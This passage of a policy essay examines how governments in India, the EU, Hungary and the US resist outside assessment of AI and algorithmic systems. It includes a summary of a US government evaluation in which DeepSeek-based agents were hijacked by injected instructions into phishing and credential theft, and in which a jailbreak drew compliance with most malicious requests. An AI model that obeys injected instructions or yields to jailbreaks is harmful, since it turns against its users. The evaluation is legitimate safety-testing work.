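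*Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines* (2010) describes two attacks. For the first, the team built a lookalike display board with a hidden chip and a radio. Someone with a phone could tell it which candidate to favour, and it would show false totals at the count. The second used a pocket-sized device that clipped onto the memory chips and rewrote the stored votes. Both attacks require someone to get inside the machine. The commission replied that its seals, guards and procedures prevented this. That is a reasonable defence if they work, but outsiders couldn't test that either.

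That August the police arrested Prasad at his home over the alleged theft of the machine from a government store in Mumbai, and they wanted to know who had supplied it. A court released him on bail a week later. Possessing a stolen government machine can be a crime, so the arrest doesn't prove that the police wanted to punish the research. But he needed a secret source only because the commission had refused access. After his arrest, a clerk thinking of leaking a police algorithm would have had good reason to hesitate.

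The team's findings stayed public, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ordered the commission to introduce paper records that let voters check the machine. Political parties had also demanded these records, and the commission had already begun trials, so the study was only part of the reason for the change. The resistance is hard to blame on one leader or party, because a coalition led by the Congress party governed India in 2010, before Modi became prime minister.

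### The summit and who got in

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 at the Paris summit and about 100 at Bletchley. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series that wasn't limited to invited guests. Attendance was also higher partly because the event combined diplomacy with something close to a trade fair.

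Before the summit opened, Gupta analysed the 793 events on its public programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40 percent of them, and companies and industry associations ran another 35 percent, leaving about 200 events for everyone else. Companies had a roundtable for chief executives, but rights groups and unions had nothing comparable. Words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" hardly appeared in the titles of the high-level sessions. Titles are only a rough guide to what people say in a session, but they show which subjects the organisers chose to advertise.

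*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* by Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) reports that the Indian government set up working groups, accredited events run by civil society and included some of these events in the main programme. But the government didn't admit civil society on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Alanoca and Okolo describe a panel of women who criticised the industry's influence. The organisers had scheduled the panel for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

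Independent experts held their own events around the summit. Hickok and colleagues ran one for more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Others included AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium. At these events, which the government allowed in its own capital, people could discuss risks that the main programme neglected. But the events had little influence on the official text.

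That text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "human rights". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" says that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and supports voluntary, industry-led measures. It also welcomes a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests, tools and good practices. An assessor with little money could use those tests on models she can already access, but the commons won't give her access to others.

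Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The signatories included China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Hungary and Denmark, which differ greatly in how they treat critics. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, also signed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told AFP that this showed the industry approved of the agenda, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). India also announced safety commitments from leading AI companies, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary too. A stricter text would have had fewer signatures, and India delayed publication by a day to collect more.

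### The reply to foreign rankings

India's government treats foreign ratings of its democracy as unfair. When Freedom House lowered India to "partly free" in 2021, the government pointed out that opposition parties governed many Indian states after free elections run by an independent commission. It also defended its treatment of Amnesty International, which had closed its Indian operations after the authorities froze its accounts. It said successive governments had refused Amnesty permission to receive foreign donations. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, called the raters self-appointed custodians of the world who couldn't accept that India wasn't seeking their approval.

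The point about state elections is strong, and no Chinese or Saudi official could make it. But it applies only to elections, and both rankings also measure civil liberties, where the treatment of Amnesty counts against India.

In 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, economists at the prime minister's advisory council, published a more detailed criticism, *Why India does poorly on global perception indices*. They objected that the indices rely on small groups of unnamed experts answering subjective questions, and that two of them put India at about the level of the 1970s Emergency, when the government jailed opponents and censored the press. They wanted Indian think tanks to produce their own rankings. Competing rankings with published methods would be useful, but only if the Indian researchers could give their own government a bad score. A think tank that relies on official grants, or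 on the Home Ministry's permission to accept foreign ones, might find that difficult.

### Is it development, sovereignty or fear of criticism?

The government says it puts development first. PIB calls this a "deployment-first philosophy" and lists more than 38,000 subsidised graphics processors for Indian developers, along with AI projects in farming, health care and education. In a country where many people can't easily see a doctor, people also die when a useful medical tool is delayed. The guidelines therefore call for rules based on evidence of harm in India. Nachiappan praises India for following its own market and needs instead of a single approach designed in the Global North.

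India, like the Gulf states, has a good case for local testing. Padmanabhuni says an assessor would have to check for regional accents, caste and religion, among other things. The government's record with companies also fits its own account. It withdrew the 2024 permission rule when startups objected, preferred voluntary measures while it thought the risks were modest, and began planning a law when it judged them greater. A government that simply feared bad news about AI would probably not consider compulsory safety tests.

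Resistance to a Western agenda explains less. At the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 India was negotiating with Washington for access to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful model to find security flaws. India wanted to use the model to test critical digital infrastructure. So it will accept foreign help in examining sensitive systems when it controls the arrangement. It also wants to depend less on foreigners. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask defence and aerospace organisations to avoid foreign frontier models, a normal security precaution.

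Neither argument explains why it should be hard to study the state's own systems. A startup gains nothing when a food department withholds its error rates, and wrongly cancelled ration cards are a development problem. Concern about foreign influence can justify some limits on foreign donations, but not refusing records to an Indian researcher funded from within India. Officials may refuse because they fear criticism or want to protect privacy, or because their department's records are too poor to provide an answer.

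## EU members: strict rules for companies, exemptions for the state

In late 2026 the European Union was already enforcing an AI law, while India was still considering one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine the developers of the most capable models. But the same law lets police forces and border agencies list their riskiest systems in a register the public can't read, and it doesn't apply to systems a state uses only for national security. Most of what outsiders know about European governments' own AI comes from lawsuits, records requests and newspapers.

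### What the largest developers have to do

The AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which few companies can afford. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

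The act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the act's duties also bind companies that don't sign.

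A company that signs promises that independent outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, will test its model. It can skip the outside test if the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could become important, because qualified people without a stake in the industry are scarce. The company also chooses the evaluator, who is therefore still under pressure to please a client. After release, the company has to give some outside evaluators free access to the model and promise not to sue those who test in good faith.

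Developers must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before release, as BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. They have two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The public sees much less, because the code asks developers to publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

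The act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert allows the office to investigate but doesn't oblige it to. The panel can't demand access to a model directly from a company, though it can ask the office to request information.

The AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement took effect on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The office can demand documents, test a model or hire independent experts to do so, and order changes. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. Many of the companies subject to these powers are American, and officials in Washington have objected to European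 scrutiny of American platforms.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the original timetable for large models' duties, as National Law Review points out, but delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The European Parliament says the necessary technical standards and support have to be ready first.

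The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits, so a city that scores claimants for fraud has probably gained 16 months before the new duties apply to it.

The amendments also divided supervision between the AI Office in Brussels and national authorities. The AI Office alone now oversees a system when the same company makes both the system and the large model behind it, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. That would include OpenAI's ChatGPT. But SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that each country's own authorities remain responsible in some areas, including policing, border control and the courts.

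### What governments kept for themselves

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Governments have a legal argument for this exemption because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

*The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption is too broad. In a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's top court distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes private companies do, where EU law can still apply to the companies. The AI Act does not make this distinction, so a court might narrow the exemption. Until then, a firm that builds a face-search tool for an intelligence service can treat the act as irrelevant.

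The act does cover ordinary police work, but requires less public disclosure. Developers and public bodies have to register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which will be public. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. A researcher may therefore be unable to find out that a police system exists, let alone ask for its error rates. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, published before the 2026 amendments, also criticised a temporary exemption until at least 2031 for high-risk systems that EU and national authorities use.

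France led the push for these exemptions. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors and interviews with participants in the negotiations. It describes how France and other governments won exceptions to the act's ban on using AI to identify people in public places. The journalists warn that police could use AI surveillance on a climate demonstration if they cited national security concerns.

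The documents are good evidence of what governments asked for, but not of how they intend to use it. A French official could have asked for the same clause out of worry about terrorism or about protesters. Either way, the governments that required outside evaluation of companies negotiated in secret to limit scrutiny of their own police.

### The Dutch court that couldn't see the model

The Dutch government's SyRI program combined personal data from different public bodies to predict who might commit tax or benefits fraud. Seven claimants, including a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, sued the state, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*. They never got to test the software, because the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators on the grounds that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour.

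The Hague District Court (2020) found that this secrecy kept it from checking the state's account of how SyRI worked. In February 2020 it ruled that the law behind the program violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the law too opaque and its safeguards too weak. The government had to stop using SyRI and didn't appeal.

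The ruling did not establish SyRI's error rate, so the program might have been fairly accurate or no better than picking names at random. The Dutch judges held the state's secrecy about the model against it, and this contributed to the government's defeat. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, by contrast, had accepted similar secrecy about the COMPAS sentencing tool.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam hand over their models

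Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, spent two years trying to get the code, trained model and training data for a system that scores citizens. It sent more than 100 information requests to authorities in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the most forthcoming. The consultancy Accenture had built a model for the city that gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, and officials used the scores to help decide whom to investigate. Some investigations only checked documents, while others reportedly involved searching people's laundry and counting their toothbrushes.

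The city gave reporters extensive material under information law but sent some of the key information by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). Lighthouse and WIRED then rebuilt the system, ran it and compared the scores of different groups. According to WIRED's account, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they found that the system was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

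Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, so the investigation did not stop it. The pause followed a warning from government-backed auditors that some of the data could produce biased results and that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. The journalists measured that bias, which Rotterdam had not done. The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

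Rotterdam became the main example in a series about "suspicion machines" because it cooperated, not because its system was unusual. Cities that refused to cooperate avoided that attention, so an official elsewhere could reasonably conclude that refusing is safer.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check. It tested the system for bias, revised it when the results were poor and then tried it on real welfare applications. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists several ethical and privacy assessments. But some biases remained in the trial, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The register gives September 2023 as the end date.

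In response to a records request, Amsterdam released several versions of the model and data on how it had judged real applicants. Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published their analysis in 2025. By comparing the versions, the journalists could see what each attempt to correct the bias had done. The city had already dropped Smart Check by then, so it had less to lose from a bad result than an agency whose model was still in use. Still, it let outsiders study an expensive failure that other cities can learn from before they buy something similar.

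### Sweden's agency refuses and another one answers

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to flag suspicious claims for a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking about it. They sent dozens of information requests, nearly all of which the authorities rejected, and went to court twice.

They eventually got the data from another state body, an inspectorate that supervises the agency. The inspectorate had used the dataset for one of its own reports, and it released the data even though the agency had refused to. According to Lighthouse Reports, the dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and included the result of each investigation. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

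The random group makes the comparison possible. Suppose investigators found mistakes in 10 percent of randomly chosen claims from women and 10 percent of those from men, but the model selected women twice as often. More frequent mistakes couldn't explain the higher selection rate. If investigators checked only the claims the model selected, they couldn't tell how often the other claims contained mistakes.

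The journalists found that the model discriminated against women, migrants, people with low incomes and people without a university degree. Their data were seven years old when they published in November 2024, and the agency could have changed the model since the data were collected. Regulators and even the agency's own data protection officer had already objected without stopping the model, but the investigation seems to have led to its suspension. It prompted the national data protection authority to intervene in June 2025, and the agency later stopped using the model, Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports.

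### Seven years for Spain's source code

The Spanish government uses software called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on their electricity bill. It applies fixed legal criteria such as income and family size, so an outsider with the code could check whether it follows the law. In 2018 the Spanish foundation Civio asked for the code. The ministry refused, and lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security.

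Spain's Supreme Court overruled them in September 2025. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges weighed these interests against the public's right to information and ordered the government to provide the source code. They treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities. Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* calls the ruling a precedent for auditing public algorithms.

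Spaniards can now use the ruling to ask for the source code of other programs. But Civio needed seven years and the money to keep appealing, and a family that BOSCO wrongly rejected in 2018 had to pay full price for electricity in the meantime. Source code would also reveal less about Rotterdam's model than about BOSCO, because the model's behaviour came from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote.

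### Do the officials' reasons hold up?

The Dutch government's fear that fraudsters would learn the rules is plausible for some systems. If a model treats missed appointments as a warning sign, a fraudster who knows this can keep them. But fraudsters can't easily change their sex or ethnic background, and Rotterdam's model relied on many characteristics that people don't control. BOSCO's rules were already in the law, so a dishonest applicant would have learned little from the code. The Swedish data showed how often the model selected different groups, not how to avoid selection. The risk of cheating can justify keeping some of a working system's indicators secret, but not its error rates.

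Security is a better reason to withhold code, because publishing it can reveal weaknesses to hackers, and a break-in at a police database could endanger witnesses. To reduce these risks, the government can remove passwords, repair faults before publication or let a few outside experts examine the code under supervision. The Spanish court took the concern seriously but decided that the public interest in checking BOSCO outweighed it. A court might reasonably decide the opposite about software that protects a power grid.

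Privacy is also a legitimate concern. To test Rotterdam's model, journalists examined personal data about people on welfare, who had not agreed to this and had good reason to object. In Sweden, the inspectorate took a less intrusive approach and released results broken down by group. Two Swedish authorities disagreed about whether the dataset was safe to release, so privacy law can't have made the refusal inevitable.

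Officials may also be reluctant because they don't know what a test would find. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Such an agency may not be hiding a known fault, since measuring bias often requires sensitive information, such as ethnicity, that the law restricts. The 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, which should weaken this excuse.

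### Hungary before and after the 2026 election

Under Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary for 16 years until 2026, the obstacles were more political. In February 2024 his government opened the Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate people and organisations it suspected of serving foreign interests. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) describes the office's targets as independent journalists, civil society groups and academics with foreign funding. A Hungarian university team with a foreign grant to test police software would have fitted that description.

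The office could harm critics without prosecuting them. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the EU's top court, concluded in February 2026 that the threat of an investigation and a stigmatising public report could make journalists censor themselves. She also found that the law interfered with freedom of association and lawyer-client confidentiality (opinion summarised in Wahl 2026, *Hungary*).

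In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. They banned Pride marches in the name of child protection and allowed police to use facial recognition for every petty offence. Until then, police could use it only for petty offences that carried a possible jail term, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. After the change, they could use it to identify someone who had jaywalked or joined a banned march, even a peaceful one.

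The AI Act bans police from identifying people in public by live facial recognition, except in cases such as terrorism and other serious crimes. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported a Commission spokesperson as saying that the legality of Hungary's system would depend on whether police matched faces live or afterwards. Rights groups argued in EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that the system was fast enough to count as live. An outside assessor could help settle the question by timing the system, but only if the police cooperated.

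An estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people, a record, marched in Budapest that summer despite the cameras, though nobody knows how many stayed at home because of them. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans at Pride events in both Budapest and Pécs. Prosecutors later charged the organisers. Hungary hadn't invoked the national-security exemption to defend using the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, so the AI Act still applied. ECNL found a year later that the use of facial recognition remained unchallenged.

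In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. Nine days later the EU's top court ruled against the 2021 law restricting what minors could see about gay and transgender people. In June prosecutors dropped the charges against the Pride organisers, and parliament voted by 135 to 44 to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). The abolition law states that the office's real purpose was to put political pressure on citizens, organisations and the press, according to Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026). V-Dem's low democracy score for Hungary covers 2025, before these events.

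The facial recognition rules lasted longer. In June the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, asked parliament to restore the narrower rules that applied before the 2025 amendments until the public could debate the technology. The police accepted that month's Budapest Pride, but the provisions that had allowed them to harass marchers were still in force. In July TASZ (2026), the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the EU court's ruling had left the ban without effect, but that the clause remained in the assembly law. It also wanted limits on facial recognition at gatherings.

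In October parliament cut anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the child protection law. *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that rights groups praised the change but still saw important gaps. Within two months of taking power, the new government had closed the office that had harassed its supporters. It may have been slower to act on the cameras because it had more urgent laws to repeal, or because surveillance looked more useful once it controlled the police.

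### What critics can force officials to do

In the Dutch, Swedish and Spanish cases, officials' decisions weren't final. A Dutch court could order a ministry to switch off its program, a Swedish inspectorate could release what another agency had withheld, and newspapers could print the results without permission. In Hungary the government had weakened such checks, but it couldn't control the EU's court and could lose an election.

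These institutions don't always help. In 2020 Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools. The program measured distances in a straight line, although a wide river divides the city, so some children were given long journeys. Qoshe's *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (2026) is a parent's account of suing and losing. The court required her to prove that the system was at fault, which is very hard without the code. The Hague court had faced a similar lack of information and counted it against the government. Even within the EU, a critic's chances therefore depend heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

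Access is also rarer than the successful cases suggest. Most of Lighthouse's 100 or more requests didn't produce a model it could test. The successful cases concerned welfare and electricity discounts. None involved measuring the errors of a police or intelligence system, where a false match can lead to an arrest and where governments fought hardest for exemptions.

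## Does the political system explain the resistance?

Police forces in EU democracies keep outsiders from testing their AI systems, much as police in China and the Gulf do. Fear of losing control may therefore not be the main reason governments resist independent assessment. They may worry about falling behind in a technological race, distrust the assessor, want to protect their own companies, or lack the skill or money to cooperate. The United States is a useful comparison because it has an elected government, leading AI companies and plenty of money for testing.

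### What each explanation predicts

A government that fears for its control would probably resist studies of its police, censorship and welfare systems most. It would probably worry more about critics at home, who can organise people, than about foreigners, and object much less to a confidential test than to publication and debate.

A government worried about an AI race would keep outsiders away from its military systems and most capable models, withhold technical results that a rival could use, and oppose letting an assessment delay a release. It would have little reason to hide a welfare model's error rates, which are useless to a rival's engineers.

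If officials resist because they distrust the assessor, their response to a test should depend on who runs it. They would turn away a rival's inspectors on almost any topic and dismiss their results, but accept the same work from their own academics or a neutral country.

Officials who want to protect national companies might allow tests of a domestic chatbot but keep its name out of the report or refuse to order a recall. They would do this even if the testers were local, and they would welcome harsh tests of foreign competitors.

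A government that lacked skill or money would leave requests unanswered, hand over poor records or run weak tests. It would have no reason to punish anyone, and it should welcome an outsider who brought her own statisticians and funding.

These motives often overlap, but some cases from the four country sections rule one of them out. Lao Dongyan teaches at a Chinese university, so distrust of foreign assessors can't explain why the authorities deleted her posts about surveillance. India limits how researchers can use foreign grants, which suggests that a shortage of money isn't its only problem. The UAE lets Americans oversee checks on G42, so it doesn't object to assessors just because they are foreign. Sweden's refusal to release data on a parental benefit model had nothing to do with a technological race.

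Fear of losing control doesn't explain the Swedish refusal very well either. The agency almost certainly wasn't expecting a revolution, and two government agencies disagreed about the decision, so the motives of the government as a whole can't explain it.

### The American tests of DeepSeek

One government's evaluation of another country's models offers a test of the distrust explanation. On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department published an evaluation of DeepSeek by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of an AI safety institute. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

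The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The security gap was much wider. In a simulated environment, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole login details. When testers used a common "jailbreaking" technique, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

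CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 did this in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In English, that is only about twice the American rate. The gap between languages was wider in a later round, when NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

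Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The White House had also instructed CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, so its political questions were part of its assignment. A Chinese official has good reason to distrust an assessor that has these instructions and answers to Lutnick. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

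But Lutnick's boasting doesn't make the measurements wrong. A gap of 94 to 8 is too wide to blame on a few badly chosen questions. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the jailbreaking test, though outsiders can't repeat the private benchmarks.

In 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, reports that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI could have left out this comparison if it only wanted to embarrass China.

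The two sides still disagreed about how good V4 was. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind. CAISI used a scale on which every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high, so it should succeed more than 90 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. Each side chose benchmarks that favoured its own country's models, but CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results.

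### What China replied to

China's government doesn't appear to have officially answered CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. It did defend DeepSeek earlier that year, but in response to bans. When South Korean government departments blocked the chatbot in February, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused them of overstretching the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson* (2025). Four days later, he made a more general statement about DeepSeek, objecting to "drawing ideological lines", according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). Both statements came more than seven months before CAISI published its results.

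In 2026 Chinese officials were responding to accusations by American officials that Chinese companies had copied American models through "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. After an accusation that summer against Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September three American security agencies named six companies and the models each had allegedly copied. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against the companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

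Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the foreign ministry didn't address any of the claims about individual companies.

Chinese officials were more openly hostile to an assessor in November 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of an intelligence agency, had predicted that China would probably use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Mao said that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety and called for new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). But the centre was forecasting what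 China would do, which is more political than counting how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests.

Beijing seems to have ignored CAISI's report but spoken up when a foreign government blocked a Chinese product, threatened sanctions or made an accusation. If it resisted assessments mainly because it distrusted the assessor, it should have attacked the report. That pattern better fits a government protecting its country's companies and reputation. Silence is weak evidence, though, because officials may have thought a reply would draw attention to results that made DeepSeek look bad.

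### An index with failures on three continents

DeepSeek also did badly with a non-government assessor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected the evidence, and seven outside experts gave the grades. One of them was Zeng Yi, who helped build China's national AI safety association.

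The experts gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). The French company Mistral came last, scoring 0.33 out of 4.3, even though the EU has some of the world's strictest AI rules. Anthropic came first with 2.66, which is only a C+. The index is harder than CAISI's report to dismiss as an American attack on China, because a Chinese expert sat on the panel and the failing companies came from three continents.

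The institute's assessment also has weaknesses. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Z.ai) took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but a company that doesn't answer also leaves the experts with less evidence in its favour. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

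Nationality didn't determine which companies took part, since China's Z.ai answered an American nonprofit while Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral did not. Much of the index relies on public documents, so neither a company nor its government could have prevented the grading by refusing access.

### The American framework that stayed secret

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In August Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the public and outside assessors couldn't read rules that the companies under review had helped shape.

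Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies can release products, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government soon produced 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

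On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. They are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that the government cites as the record of its legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

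The government's reasons fit two of the rival explanations. Its argument that disclosure could gravely damage national security fits fear of a race, and its argument that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists fits the protection of companies. Both reasons are plausible for the 28 messages, since a foreign hacker would like to know who has early access to a powerful model. They are less convincing for withholding the entire framework, because officials could black out the technical details and still explain who decides what. Protect Democracy can at least ask a judge to review these reasons.

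American officials have also been slow to release findings about Chinese models. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. If this account is right, the testers had enough skill and money, but publication depended on politicians.

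### When a government punishes a company for its safeguards

Governments can also put pressure on a developer. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards prohibiting domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from products it supplied to the Pentagon. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon.

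In *From oversight to coercion*, Clemson University philosopher Michael Gregory uses this case to argue that authoritarian governments often control technology without censoring anyone. He says they attack the legitimacy of protections, for example by calling them "woke", and make them expensive to keep. "Safety" then comes to mean keeping systems under the state's control rather than protecting the public. He warns that giving such a government more power to regulate AI may not protect citizens, because the government can use safety rules to force companies to obey.

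Gregory compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the government has contracts worth 6 to give to two companies, and a company that drops its safeguards loses 1 through public anger. If both keep their safeguards, they share the work and earn 3 each. If only one drops them, it gets all the work and earns 5, while the other earns nothing. If both drop them, they earn 2 each. Each company does better by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had kept them. The government could remove the dilemma by dividing the work equally regardless of safeguards, because a company that dropped them would then lose 1 and gain nothing. Gregory complains that the government maintains the dilemma on purpose.

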